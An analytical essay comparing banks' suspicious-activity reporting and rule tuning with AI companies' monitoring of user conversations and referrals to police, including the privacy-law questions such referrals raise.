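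Tumbler Ridge probably explains much of the increase, but not necessarily all of it. OpenAI had started revising its criteria earlier, its detection may have improved, and the two figures may not measure the same thing.

Almost all the pressure on OpenAI has been to do more to prevent harm. After the attack, ministers demanded a meeting and a province sued. In June a group of US states began investigating the company over possible harm to users, according to PBS's *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm*. The news rarely covers people OpenAI reports by mistake and never covers those a reviewer rightly leaves alone.

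Yet the attack provided very little new evidence. It showed that a user with no stated plan can go on to kill, which nobody had reason to doubt, and it did not make the next user who describes a shooting noticeably more likely to carry one out. But the consequences for OpenAI of missing such a person became much more serious. A company that lowers its reporting threshold for that reason may lower it too far, and outsiders would find it hard to notice.

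OpenAI still refers far fewer people than a large US bank does. The 19 large US banks in the 2017 survey averaged about 8,400 SARs each per quarter, roughly 42 times OpenAI's latest figure. OpenAI also seems to start most urgent contacts with the authorities itself, since governments sent it only 28 emergency requests for user data in the first half of 2026.

### Four days in Florida

Anthropic also refers users to the authorities. On 26 September 2026 a woman in Florida allegedly told Claude that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office, and the next day she wrote that she had a new gun. *'You are never truly anonymous'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's monitoring sent the messages to human reviewers, who alerted law enforcement. Deputies arrested her at home without incident. She faced a felony charge by 30 September, well within the 30 days a bank has to file a suspicious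 activity report.

The sheriff says she later explained that she uses AI like a diary. Florida's law covers threats that another person may be able to view, so her lawyer could argue that she thought only a machine would read her messages. Her statement about the gun is a fairly strong reason for a quick referral, whatever she meant by it. She had named a target and said she had the means, so her messages were much closer to the former manager's case than to the school scenes.

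Anthropic's privacy policy allows it to share data when it believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm to people or property. This standard is broader than OpenAI's because it includes property and does not require the harm to be imminent. But the policy only permits Anthropic to contact the police and doesn't require it to, so it reveals little about the threshold its reviewers use.

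Speed depends on having enough reviewers. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes "a tiny group" that has to search millions of ChatGPT messages and can't keep up. A lower threshold gives such a team more cases to investigate and write up. Unless the company hires more people, the team may not review the man's plan to wait outside the office on Friday until Saturday.

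### Whether the referrals are right

OpenAI says its referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots. It has not published how many led to an arrest, how many involved a named target, or how many ended when the police found nothing to worry about. Its October post linked to two news stories as support, one about the Brazilian farmer and one about a cyberstalking case in Florida.

The farmer's case can't be among the 200. He left custody on 13 August after 54 days, so the police must have arrested him around 20 June, before the third quarter began. That doesn't make the referral wrong, but it leaves at most one example from the quarter.

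Better records would help only up to a point. If the police visit a man and he never attacks anyone, either the visit worked or he was harmless all along, and the file will look the same in both cases. Banks have less of this problem because the transfers they report have already happened, and a detective can still trace the money years later.

OpenAI could publish the share of referrals in which the police found a weapon or signs of preparation, and the share they closed without action. It could also have independent experts reread a sample of cases that fell just short of a referral, much as some banks investigate activity just below their alert thresholds. The company has promised a Community Safety Report with "relevant data" every six months, starting in early 2027. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026), the October post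 does not define the warning signs that OpenAI looks for.

### Laws that require a report

No general US federal rule requires an AI company to report a user who threatens violence, so OpenAI makes such referrals voluntarily. If the police then seek the user's conversations, OpenAI's policy on government requests allows it to release their content only in response to a warrant or its equivalent, or in an emergency that involves a danger of death or serious injury (OpenAI, 2026). When a government demands a user's data, the company normally tells the user before disclosing it, unless the law forbids this or a warning could be dangerous.

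European Union law comes closer to imposing a duty to report. Article 18 of the Digital Services Act requires hosting services, which store information for their users, to alert the authorities promptly if they learn of anything that raises a suspicion of a crime threatening someone's life or safety, including a crime that is only likely to happen. That wording is nearer to a bank's "reason to suspect" than to "credible and imminent", and a strict reading could cover the school scenes. But it is unclear how far a private conversation with a chatbot counts as hosting.

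British Columbia's attorney general has asked the federal government to amend the Criminal Code to ensure accountability for AI, The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026) reported in September. Accountability could mean a duty to report dangerous users or liability for what a chatbot tells them. If Canada copied its reporting system for banks, the reports would go to an office like FINTRAC, which could set aside a report about the woman who is angry with her sister before a police officer saw her name.

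## How lists of warning signs are written, tested and revised

Bank analysts and AI reviewers mostly find the patterns they were taught to look for. FinCEN publishes many of the patterns it wants banks to know, and its work on funnel accounts shows how a few early cases become a rule in a bank's software. AI companies describe misuse in threat reports, but another company would struggle to turn most of these reports into rules it could test.

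### From a Mexican cash limit to a US advisory

In June 2010 Mexico announced limits on deposits of US cash at its banks. Drug gangs that earned dollars in the United States then needed other ways to bring the money home, and FinCEN warned US banks in 2011 and 2012 that more of it was passing through funnel accounts. FinCEN's third advisory, *Update on U.S. Currency Restrictions in Mexico* (28 May 2014), defines a funnel account as one that receives several cash deposits in one area, often below the reporting threshold, with the money soon withdrawn in another area.

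In FinCEN's example, a produce company that operates only in Southern California receives small cash deposits in Chicago, Indianapolis and Minneapolis. It then wires money to a textile manufacturer in China, although it has no obvious use for textiles. In the full scheme, called trade-based money laundering, a broker has such goods shipped to Mexico and sold there. The gang receives the pesos without having to move its dollars across the border as cash.

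The advisory lists other red flags. A depositor may know nothing about the business that owns the account, because gangs sometimes pay students or casual workers to make deposits. The handwriting on a check may change between the signature and the payee's name, because the account holder signed it blank. No red flag is enough by itself.

### Why reports rose from 123 to nearly 10,000

Shasky Calvery (2015), then FinCEN's director, said in a speech that institutions had filed 123 suspicious activity reports (SARs) that mentioned funnel accounts in "the 2012-2013 timeframe" and nearly 10,000 during 2014. She described this as a drastic improvement in what FinCEN collects. If the 123 reports cover two full years, the annual number rose about 160-fold.

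Banks may have found laundering that they would otherwise have missed, but the idea of a funnel account was not new to them in 2014, because FinCEN had already described it twice. The advisory also asked banks to write "Funnel Account" in any report where they suspected one. A bank that had reported "cash deposits in several states" in 2013 could report the same activity under the new name a year later, and the count of funnel account reports would rise without any improvement in detection.

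In 2015, FinCEN sent banks a confidential advisory about the finances of the terrorist group ISIL. According to Shasky Calvery, some of the resulting reports covered activity that banks had already reported without realising it was connected with ISIL. Relabelling this activity can be useful because investigators who search for ISIL will now find those reports, but it doesn't identify new suspects.

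A third possibility is that nervous compliance departments reported every account that matched the advisory's description, including those of students whose families pay in cash from another state. In September 2014, FinCEN also ordered some Los Angeles businesses to keep extra records, which may have drawn attention to the subject.

FinCEN could separate these explanations because it holds the old reports. It could search those from 2012 and 2013 for cash deposited in one place and soon withdrawn in another, whatever the bank called it. If it found 4,000 such reports, relabelling could account for a large part of the rise. It could also take a random sample of 200 reports from 2014 and check how many were about customers nobody had reported before, and how many of those helped a case. Without such a check, the rise is good evidence that banks read the advisory but weak evidence that they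 caught more launderers.

FinCEN still counts reports by the codes it asks banks to include in them. In an August 2025 advisory on Chinese money laundering networks, it asked for the term "CMLN-2025-A003" (FinCEN, 2025). A unique code makes reports easy to find, but because the code is new, the number of reports containing it is bound to start at zero and go up.

A typology developed for one crime can also apply to another. FinCEN's *Supplemental Advisory on Identifying and Reporting Human Trafficking and Related Activity* (2020) includes funnel accounts among four laundering methods it adds to earlier guidance. A rule written to find drug money may therefore also find human traffickers, and an analyst who sees the pattern shouldn't assume which crime is behind it.

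### Turning the typology into a rule

The advisory doesn't say how much cash or how many days should trigger an alert, so each bank has to choose. Suppose a bank flags an account if, within 30 days, it receives at least three cash deposits outside its home state that total $20,000 or more, and 80% of the money leaves within five days. The $20,000 is a guess. To test it, the bank applies the rule to last year's transactions with lower limits and asks analysts to review some of the accounts below the line. The figures here are invented:

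| Out-of-state cash in 30 days | Accounts | Accounts reviewed | Worth a SAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30,000 or more | 60 | 60 | 15 |
| $20,000–$29,999 | 150 | 150 | 12 |
| $10,000–$19,999 | 900 | 100 | 4 |
| $5,000–$9,999 | 4,000 | 100 | 0 |

The existing rule produces 210 alerts and 27 SARs, or about one SAR for every eight alerts. In a sample of 100 accounts from the band just below it, analysts would report 4, which suggests about 36 in the whole band. That is more than the rule produces now, but the bank would have to review 900 more alerts, or 25 for each SAR. Because the sample is small, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 90.

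Despite the zero in the bottom row, many of the 4,000 accounts could be worth reporting. If 120 of them (3%) were, a sample of 100 would still contain none about one time in 20.

Comparing groups of customers can make the choice easier. Suppose 60 of the 100 accounts sampled in the third row belong to students who withdraw cash near their college after their parents deposit it at home, and none of the 60 is worth reporting. All four suspicious accounts are then among the other 40. If the bank lowers the limit to $10,000 for everyone except students, it gets about 360 more alerts and the same 36 SARs. It should keep the $20,000 limit for students rather than exempt them, because gangs recruit students to move money this way.

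If a rule has produced 300 alerts in a year and no SAR, probably fewer than 1% of its alerts are worth reporting, at least in the analysts' judgement. The bank may have no customers who commit that crime, criminals may have changed their methods, or the analysts may not recognise the crime when they see it. To check the last possibility, the bank can add a fictitious account that fits the typology and see whether anyone escalates it. If analysts catch the test account and the real alerts still produce no SARs, the bank can retire the rule but review a few matching accounts each year in case the method comes back.

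### What a model learns from old reports

The rule treats $19,999 and $20,000 as completely different. A machine learning model can instead score each account on hundreds of details and learn from past cases how much each one matters. It might learn that cash from another state is normal for a haulage company but unusual for a dentist.

The white paper *Using Automation and AI to Combat Money Laundering* (Basu and Tetteh, 2024) says that banks have begun to see that fixed rules can't deal effectively with laundering. It comes from an industry-led research programme, and many software companies make similar claims. Independent comparisons are scarce, partly because banks seldom let outsiders study their customers' transactions.

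A peer-reviewed 2020 study by Martin Jullum and colleagues used data from DNB, Norway's largest bank. Their model picked out transactions to investigate better than the bank's existing method did. It performed better when its training data included alerts that analysts had cleared, along with reported cases and ordinary transactions. But the researchers trained it to predict which transactions the bank would report, so the result can't show whether it found more laundering.

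A model trained on a bank's past suspicious activity reports copies the bank's habits. Suppose a bank has 100 launderers. It has reported the 50 who use cash and missed the 50 who use false invoices. A model that copies the bank perfectly will find all 50 cash launderers and none of the others. Its recall is 100% when measured against the bank's records, but its real recall is 50%. It also learns to treat false invoices as a sign of innocence, because the records list those 50 launderers as ordinary customers.

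Training on old reports can also exaggerate a sign's importance. A model trained on the money transfer companies' smuggling reports would give great weight to the lack of a family tie, because a few companies gave it as a reason thousands of times. A model trained in 2013 would have had only about 123 reports naming funnel accounts.

A bank can reduce the problem if its analysts also investigate accounts picked at random, including some with low scores. It can also start from cases that investigators have confirmed. FinCEN did this after it discovered, in a health care fraud case, that corrupt check-cashing businesses were helping the fraudsters. It built a set of weighted rules from the known offenders' behavior and used them to look for similar businesses elsewhere. This method still misses offenders who behave unlike the ones already caught, but it doesn't depend on what banks happened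 to report.

### Banks seldom learn which reports helped

In the tuning example, the last column records the analysts' judgments. It would be better to count the reports that helped an investigation, but a bank usually can't. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022) found that law enforcement agencies largely don't record how they use the reports or how the reports affect their cases, so FinCEN can't give banks comprehensive feedback on which reports were useful.

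Congress had tried to fix this with a law passed in 2021, which told the Department of Justice to produce yearly statistics, including how often reports contributed to arrests and convictions. None of the agencies the department contacted supplied the figures. GAO made two recommendations and now lists both as implemented. The department has surveyed its agencies about what they could record and involved its statistical experts, and its second annual report contained more data. But GAO says only that the department "may be able to" provide further statistics.

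In February 2024 GAO reported that the government still had no complete data on the outcomes of its illicit finance investigations, because each agency kept its own. The response rate for FinCEN's user surveys was only 2–10% between 2018 and 2022. Banks and other institutions told GAO that they wanted more news about priority threats and more advice on writing SARs.

Banks do get some feedback. FinCEN calls its meetings with banks and law enforcement, known as FinCEN Exchange, a "critical feedback loop", according to Sidley's *Evolving AML/CFT Expectations and Enforcement Priorities*. Recent meetings have covered drug trafficking organisations and terrorism involving Iran. These meetings can help a bank write a new rule, but the bank needs to know what came of its own reports to tell whether its $20,000 limit is right.

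The tax authority's programme, CI-FIRST, comes closer. When IRS Criminal Investigation announced it in March 2025, the agency promised to give banks measurable results on how its agents use SARs and advice on what to put in them. Its headquarters would work with the largest banks and its local offices with smaller ones. An official of the Wolfsberg Group, an association of large banks, welcomed the plan and called the lack of feedback "a major barrier". In the announcement, the agency didn't promise a verdict on each report, but even totals by typology would help. If a bank learned that agents had used 9 of its 40 funnel account reports and none of its 200 structuring reports, it would know to look at its structuring rule first.

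### A proposal to judge banks by results

In April 2026, FinCEN proposed judging banks' anti-money-laundering programmes by their effectiveness rather than "mere technical compliance" (FinCEN, 2026). It pointed out that the existing rules set no standard for effectiveness. In FinCEN's press release, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Washington had asked banks to measure success "by the volume of paperwork".

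Under FinCEN's proposed rule, if a bank has set up its programme properly, regulators could take certain kinds of action against it only for the most serious failures in running it, and they would have to consult FinCEN first. Paul, Weiss' *FinCEN Proposes Program Rule to Fundamentally Reform BSA/AML Compliance* adds that the proposal is meant to reward banks for giving law enforcement highly useful information and for innovative work with "demonstrable outputs".

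This could make it easier to drop a useless rule. Many banks probably keep such rules, even though they waste analysts' time, because dropping one risks an argument with an examiner. Orrick's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Modernize AML/CFT Program Requirements* (2026) suggests that little would change, because the basic structure of banks' duties would stay the same.

The lack of feedback is a bigger difficulty. A bank can't prove that its reports are useful if the agencies that read them don't record which ones they used. It would have to rely on things it can count, such as alerts, reports and replies to official requests, which are close to the paperwork that Bessent criticised.

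The comment period ended on 9 June. The Federal Reserve, which had not joined the other bank regulators in April, proposed a matching rule in July. Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) still described the plan as a proposal on 26 October.

### Threat reports from AI companies

AI companies' threat reports collect cases in which the company has already acted. Parts of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) come close to a typology. The report sets out the usual pattern of romance scams and describes a network in Cambodia that posed as a dating agency for young men in Indonesia. The scammers wrote some ChatGPT prompts by hand and also used an automated chatbot. Digital Watch's *AI misuse in online scams involving OpenAI models* mentions another fraud from the same report, in which people posed as lawyers and charged advance fees for nonexistent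 recovery services.

In August, OpenAI closed the accounts of a criminal network believed to operate from Southeast Asia. Bîzgă (2026), in *OpenAI shuts down ChatGPT accounts used by organized scam networks*, says the group used ChatGPT to invent personas, translate conversations, write promotional material and help run its internal operations. Anthropic's September report, the source of the dating-app and Moonshot cases described earlier, covers seven kinds of harm over about eight months.

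Another company would want to know whether it could look for the same signs. Four of them vary a good deal in how much they narrow the search:

| Sign | Case | Who else does this |
|---|---|---|
| Translates chats with strangers | Southeast Asian network | Travellers, shops with foreign customers |
| Invents a person with a photo and life story | Southeast Asian network, dating-app studio | Novelists, game designers |
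| Writes as a lawyer and asks for a fee | Fake lawyers | Lawyers and their secretaries |
| Sends variants of one prompt from hundreds of accounts | Distillation campaigns | Resellers, large companies that use a template |

The first three signs are a fair description of what scammers do. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) had already described fraud networks using ChatGPT for scripts, impersonation and translation. But these signs don't distinguish scammers from other people. If 90% of romance scammers and 5% of honest users translate their chats, a company that flagged translation would flag one honest user in 20. The fourth sign is much more useful because few innocent customers control hundreds of accounts.

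Case studies can't show how often a warning sign appears among honest users, because they begin with accounts the company has decided to ban. To find out, the company would also have to look for the same sign in a random sample of ordinary accounts.

The companies know which accounts they banned, but often don't know whether the crime continued. Anthropic says it disrupted the activity in every case in its September report. A ban doesn't show whether the scammers gave up or moved to another platform, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) observes that offenders seldom limit themselves to one. For one influence operation, OpenAI looked outside its own records and found online activity consistent with some of the tactics the user had described.

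Scams leave better evidence than most misuse, because victims complain and payments go through banks. Morrison Foerster notes that in September 2026 FinCEN published an analysis of 33,904 reports on investment scams run by overseas scam centres, involving about $12.7 billion. An AI company that bans a group of accounts could check whether complaints naming the same fake firm stop. It might also learn more about who was using the accounts. OpenAI found signs of human trafficking and forced labour in some of the compounds behind the August case, so some of the banned users may have been victims themselves.

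### Deciding what to publish

A published sign can help other companies, but scammers can read it too. Suppose one AI company finds a sign that catches 40 of every 100 scammers on its service. It publishes the sign, and four other companies of the same size start to use it. If half the scammers change their behaviour, each company catches 20, or 100 in total. Publication reduces the total only if more than 80% of the scammers adapt. (This assumes that the other companies would not have found the sign themselves.)

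How many criminals adapt to a warning sign depends on how hard the sign is to avoid. If banks look for checks filled in with different handwriting, a gang can easily have one person fill in the whole check. It can't so easily stop depositing cash in one city and withdrawing it in another, because moving money between cities is the purpose of the account. It could drive the cash instead, but would risk losing all of it at a traffic stop. Many warning signs in AI conversations are also easy to avoid, since a scammer can reword a prompt in seconds. Links between accounts are harder to avoid, because running hundreds of accounts that have nothing in common takes more money and work.

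So it makes sense to publish signs that are hard to avoid and to share the others privately. FinCEN does both, though its private advisories circulate widely. Institutions opened one of them, the 2015 ISIL advisory, more than 34,000 times in its first week and more than 73,000 times by September. Exact limits are the best candidates for secrecy, as the public $10,000 threshold shows.

### An entry that another company could test

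A useful AI typology would describe the crime and give a sign precise enough for software to check. It would also cover which innocent people show the sign, how often they do, and how to find out whether a flag was right. The following entry is loosely based on the fake lawyers, and all its figures are invented.

| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Fraud | Someone poses as a lawyer, contacts people who have lost money to a scam, and asks for a fee to recover it |
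| Sign | Within 30 days, one account writes as three or more differently named lawyers and asks for payment before any work |
| Innocent users who show it | Marketing agencies with several law firms as clients, sellers of letter templates, fraud trainers |
| Test on known scams | Flags 45 of 60 scam accounts that played no part in writing the entry |
| Test on ordinary use | Flags 28 of 200,000 accounts picked at random, of which reviewers judge 8 to be scams |
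| Outside check | Public registers of lawyers, calls to the named firms, victims' complaints |
| Response | A person reviews the account, with no automatic ban |
| Easiest way to avoid it | A separate account for each lawyer's name |
| Who may see it | Other AI companies see everything, and the public sees the sign without the numbers |
| Next review | In six months, with retirement if it catches fewer than 15 of the next 60 known scams |

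The 75% recall on the known scams is probably an overestimate, because the 60 accounts are ones the company had caught. In the random sample, 8 of the 28 flags (29%) were correct. If the company has ten million accounts, it can expect about 1,400 flags, 1,000 of them on innocent users. A review team could reasonably check that many, but banning every flagged account automatically would produce far too many mistakes.

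Without the outside check, the count of 8 scams would only reflect the reviewers' opinion. Checking a register of lawyers wouldn't settle every case, because a scammer can use a real lawyer's name, but calling the firm usually would.

Another company could repeat both tests on its own accounts before using the entry. If it sold mainly to marketing agencies that serve law firms, the same sign might flag 500 innocent accounts in 200,000 instead of 20. It would then need another sign, such as messages to people who never contacted the firm, or it could leave the entry out.

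## Where the comparison with banking fails

The fake-lawyer entry works much like a bank's rule for funnel accounts. A scam leaves payments and victims that somebody can check, but many harmful conversations leave no payments or victims to check. An AI company also reads more personal material than a bank does and works under different privacy law, but it can often act before harm happens.

### Payments and thoughts

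A payment is an act, and by the time the bank sees the dealer's cash, he has deposited it. A conversation can also contain acts, such as telling an AI agent to send a phishing email, but much of it consists of questions, fiction, confessions and ideas the user soon drops.

Suarez and Mieczkowski (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, and the Fourth Amendment*, write that people treat chatbots as "diary, therapist, and lawyer at once". They point out that a web search is a few words long, while a prompt is often a paragraph in which the user reveals a motive or state of mind. This makes chat histories valuable to prosecutors. Racovsky (2026), in *ChatGPT como testigo*, reports that The Washington Post found at least 12 court cases in two years that involved such histories.

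An outline published by the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces cites a survey in which half of AI users did not know that a court could demand their ChatGPT conversations. In the same survey, 56% of people had asked a chatbot for legal advice.

Once AI users find out that their conversations are monitored, some will probably write less. Lawyers call it a chilling effect when people avoid lawful speech or reading because somebody may be watching. EFF, a digital rights group, expects monitoring to discourage people from using AI to learn, express themselves and seek help.

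The best evidence that monitoring deters innocent people comes from Wikipedia. In June 2013 the press revealed that the US National Security Agency was monitoring online activity on a large scale. *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (2025) cites a study which found that traffic to Wikipedia articles on privacy-sensitive topics fell immediately and significantly afterward. Nearly all the readers who stayed away must have been innocent, since reading an encyclopedia is hardly ever part of a crime. But they were worried about a government, and monitoring by a company may deter fewer people.

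The same paper cites research in which personal legal threats and some kinds of government surveillance caused more self-censorship than the wording of a law did. If chatbot users react the same way, news of one arrest over a Claude conversation could lead more people to censor themselves than the wording of a privacy policy would.

Payment records are intimate too. A bank can see monthly payments to a psychiatrist, a donation to a mosque and a hotel bill in the customer's own town. In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), a U.S. Supreme Court case about phone location data, Justice Neil Gorsuch doubted that most Americans expect no privacy in the records their banks, pharmacists and doctors hold. The intimacy of payment records is a good reason to worry more about bank monitoring, but AI conversations can reveal more. An AI company may see thoughts that a patient has not yet dared to tell a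 psychiatrist, while the bank sees only the $180 payment for the appointment.

### From Miller to Chatrie

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches by the government. Police who want to search someone's private papers usually need a warrant, which a judge grants only if there is good reason to expect the search to find evidence of a crime.

Bank records have much weaker protection. In 1974 the Supreme Court upheld the Bank Secrecy Act, partly because the Act covered specific kinds of transaction and did not let the government see banks' records without legal process (de Mello Barreto, 2025, *Balancing Safety and Privacy*).

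Two years later, in *United States v. Miller*, the Court considered the cancelled checks and deposit slips of a man accused of running an illegal whiskey still. It ruled that he had no reasonable expectation of privacy in them because he had given them to his bank voluntarily, the bank's staff had seen them in the ordinary course of business, and he had taken the risk that the bank would pass them on. This reasoning, which became known as the third-party doctrine, helps explain why agencies can search FinCEN's database without a warrant. By Anthony's account, they did so 63.9 million times in fiscal 2025.

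The Court limited the doctrine in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Police had no warrant when they obtained phone company records showing roughly where a suspect's phone had been. The Court ruled that they needed one, at least for seven or more days of records. It reasoned that these records reveal far more about a person's life than bank records do, and that people don't really choose to share them, because it is hard to take part in modern society without a phone.

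*Chatrie*, decided in June 2026, went further. After a robbery at a credit union in Virginia, police used a warrant to get Google's data on every phone within 150 metres. Six of the nine justices agreed that this was a search, although it involved only about two hours of data. The government argued that the suspect had chosen to turn on Google's Location History. Justice Elena Kagan replied for the majority that using a phone in ordinary ways doesn't count as sharing private information with a company. She compared the location records to emails, documents and photographs, which users reasonably regard as their own even when Google stores them.

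The *Chatrie* opinion does not mention AI, but its reasoning fits a chat history fairly well. When de Mello Barreto applied *Carpenter* to chatbots in 2025, the main weakness in the case for protecting conversations was that users type each question deliberately, whereas a phone's location is recorded automatically. After *Chatrie*, a deliberate choice to use a service weighs much less against protection.

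The difference between banks and AI companies could also shrink if bank records gained more legal protection. Gorsuch wants to abandon the third-party doctrine, and Anthony wants to require police to get a warrant for bank data. But the majority in *Chatrie* repeated that location data is "qualitatively different" from bank records, and so left *Miller* in force.

### How courts treat chat histories

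The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (May 2026) found no federal decision on whether users have a reasonable expectation of privacy in their chatbot histories. Courts have disagreed on related questions. A federal appeals court decided in 2010 that police need a warrant for the content of emails. Pennsylvania's highest court decided in 2025 that people have no reasonable expectation of privacy in their Google searches, but it ruled before *Chatrie*.

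The ruling that worried chatbot users most was *United States v. Heppner* (Rakoff, 2026). An executive accused of defrauding investors of more than $150 million used Claude to work on his defence after learning that he was a target of the investigation. The FBI later seized about 31 documents recording these exchanges from his home. Jed Rakoff, a federal judge in New York, held that attorney-client privilege did not protect the documents, because Claude is not a lawyer and the executive could not reasonably expect confidentiality when Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to disclose users' data to third parties.

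Lawfare, a legal website, objects that the judge gave too much weight to the privacy policy. Law firms store privileged documents with cloud companies without losing the privilege, provided the companies take reasonable steps to keep them confidential. The case is little guide to when police need a warrant, because the agents had one and the defence did not challenge it.

In practice, US investigators usually get a warrant. In *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, Pfefferkorn (2026) argues that the Stored Communications Act, a federal law from 1986, requires one for the user's prompts and the model's replies. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, has a vaguer policy than OpenAI's that mentions subpoenas and court orders as well as warrants.

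Investigators can also start from a conversation and use a warrant to find its author. In 2025 federal investigators knew a suspect in a child exploitation case only by an online username. The suspect had told an undercover agent about asking ChatGPT what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q, a character from Star Trek. Prosecutors obtained a warrant that required OpenAI to identify whoever had typed that prompt. Pfefferkorn points out that a company able to find one such account could probably list everyone who had typed a particular prompt. By contrast, US agencies start with a named suspect when they ask banks to search their records under section 314(a).

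The Stored Communications Act may also restrict what an AI company can volunteer to the police. De Mello Barreto lists several exceptions to the privacy rules, including the user's consent and emergencies in which the company reasonably believes somebody is in immediate danger of death or serious injury. The four evenings of school scenes described earlier might not qualify as an emergency. The company could argue its users consented by accepting its privacy policy, but lawyers often question that kind of consent. An AI company might therefore break the law by reporting an oddity it can't explain, as a bank is required to do.

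### Scanning by choice and by order

The Fourth Amendment restrains the government, not private companies. If an AI company's reviewers choose to read a conversation and lawfully send it to the police, an officer can read the same messages without a warrant. *USA v. Peter Braun*, from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Wisconsin, states that police may repeat a private party's search if they don't go beyond it. The officer would normally need a warrant to read the rest of the account.

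Banks must both look for suspicious activity and report it. If Congress ordered AI companies to scan every conversation, however, a court might decide that the companies were acting for the government and that each scan was a government search. The law on child sexual abuse material avoids this problem because it requires online companies to report what they find but not to look for it. A federal appeals court has written that "mandated reporting is different than mandated searching", and Park (2025) makes the same distinction in the Columbia Law Review.

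If companies have a duty to report but no duty to look, they can avoid reports by looking less. De Mello Barreto suggests that AI companies might run models on users' own devices, or use encryption that prevents the company from reading conversations. Companies that keep looking could report too much. CIGI's *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?* warns that a legal duty would push them to err on the side of caution, for much the same reason that fines push banks into defensive filing.

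JURIST's *Canada moves to regulate social media and AI chatbots* (2026) describes a milder proposal from Canada's government, a bill introduced in June that would require companies to report their criteria and procedures for notifying the police about dangerous users. According to The Star's *Canada's move to rein in AI chatbots* (2026), the bill covers chatbots but not private messaging apps such as WhatsApp. It would therefore apply to a threat typed to ChatGPT but not to the same threat sent to a friend on WhatsApp.

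European Union law restricts voluntary scanning more than US law does. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company needs a legal basis to process personal data. A bank can cite its legal duty to monitor payments. An AI company that scans by choice will usually have to show that its legitimate interests outweigh those of its users. It also faces stricter rules for data about health, religion and sex life, which conversations often contain. EU governments can't easily order companies to scan, because the Digital Services Act forbids them to impose a general duty to monitor on the online services it covers. Fines for privacy violations can be substantial. PYMNTS notes that Italy fined the maker of the companion chatbot Replika €5 million.

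A company that scans messages by choice can widen its search or stop altogether without an examiner asking why. A user whose messages a stranger has read may not care whether a law required it, but De Mello Barreto argues that a statute could improve users' privacy by limiting what companies look for and keep.

### No earlier crime

Money laundering presupposes an earlier crime. A drug dealer who deposits his earnings has already sold the drugs, so the money has a criminal origin even if the bank never discovers it. A conversation with an AI may come before any crime, and the user may have no harmful intent, or intentions that are mixed or only half formed.

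Suppose a new mother writes that she keeps picturing herself dropping her baby. Such thoughts are common after a birth, and they usually frighten parents because they don't want to act on them. A man who asks how to read his wife's messages may be worried about her safety and also want to control her. The man with a grudge against his former manager asks about sentences for assault on the third day and asks for a plan on the nineteenth. He may have intended nothing on the third day, in which case even a perfect monitor would have found no hidden purpose then.

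This makes it harder to score a detector. Calculating recall and the false-positive rate requires labeling each case as harmful or harmless, but the man's conversation starts harmless and becomes harmful. If the company flagged him on the third day, it is unclear whether the flag was a false alarm or an early success. The harm window that Pramod and colleagues use solves part of the problem for AI agents, because an agent's first harmful commitment appears in the transcript, but a person's decision to hurt somebody may not appear anywhere.

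An AI assistant can influence whether a user commits a crime. A bank doesn't persuade customers to sell drugs by processing their deposits, but a chatbot's reply might calm a user down or encourage an attack. A woman is suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn.

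The evidence that would show whether a user intends harm is often outside the conversation. CIGI explains that professional threat assessors consider a person's history and access to weapons as well as their words, and that even they struggle. In the Tumbler Ridge case, the police already knew about the shooter's mental-health crises and the guns in her home, while OpenAI had only the conversations.

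Banks do look for some crimes that have not happened yet. Terrorists may pay for an attack with honest wages, so a bank looking for terrorist financing may have no criminal proceeds to trace. This is the part of banking most like an AI company's task, but its record is not encouraging. The US commission on the September 2001 attacks estimated that the plot cost $400,000 to $500,000 and found that the hijackers' transactions were unremarkable and essentially invisible among all the others.

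### Acting before the harm

When banks infer a customer's purpose, they mostly do so from numbers and after the payment has gone through. They can sometimes stop a payment immediately, such as when the recipient's name is on a sanctions list. An AI assistant reads the user's request in the user's own words, and it can ask a question, leave out the dangerous part of an answer or refuse before the user receives anything.

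Low precision therefore matters less. In the earlier example where one conversation in 10,000 was harmful, the cross-account monitor wrongly flagged 14,699 conversations per million. At 20 minutes each, an analyst would need about 4,900 hours to review these false alarms. If the assistant instead asked a question that an honest user could answer in ten seconds, they would take about 41 hours of users' time, spread over thousands of people. A bank could hardly justify a system in which fewer than 1% of alerts were right, but an AI company could if most flags led only to a question or a more careful answer.

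Early flags also become more useful. They give a human reviewer little to judge, but they come in time for the assistant to ask whether the company has approved the phishing drill. The assistant can keep helping with the harmless steps and withhold the one that would complete an attack.

Monitoring for some kinds of AI misuse need not be as slow, expensive and often wrong as it is at banks. Its advantage over bank monitoring is greatest when the user needs something from the assistant that is hard to get elsewhere.

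An AI company can't prevent harm by refusing to answer if the user doesn't need its help, as when someone already has a gun. Banning the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account did not stop her. With threats like hers, the company is in the same position as a bank, because it suspects somebody and can only decide whether to report the suspicion.

### One catastrophe and many frauds

Most of the harm from laundering is spread over many cases. If banks catch 900 of 1,000 similar launderers, they prevent roughly nine-tenths of the preventable harm, and they can study those 900 cases to improve their rules. A few kinds of AI misuse, such as help with a biological weapon, could cause an enormous loss in a single case. If a monitor has a 90% chance of catching a lone attacker, he still has a one-in-ten chance of getting through. The AI company also has few or no past cases to learn from, so it has to test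 its monitor on people posing as attackers.

A larger possible loss justifies more false alarms. Under the rule described earlier, the number of mistaken refusals worth accepting for each attacker refused is the loss prevented divided by the cost of a mistake. In the phishing example, refusing an attacker prevented an average loss of $20,000 and refusing an honest user cost that user $20, so up to 1,000 mistaken refusals were acceptable for each attacker refused.

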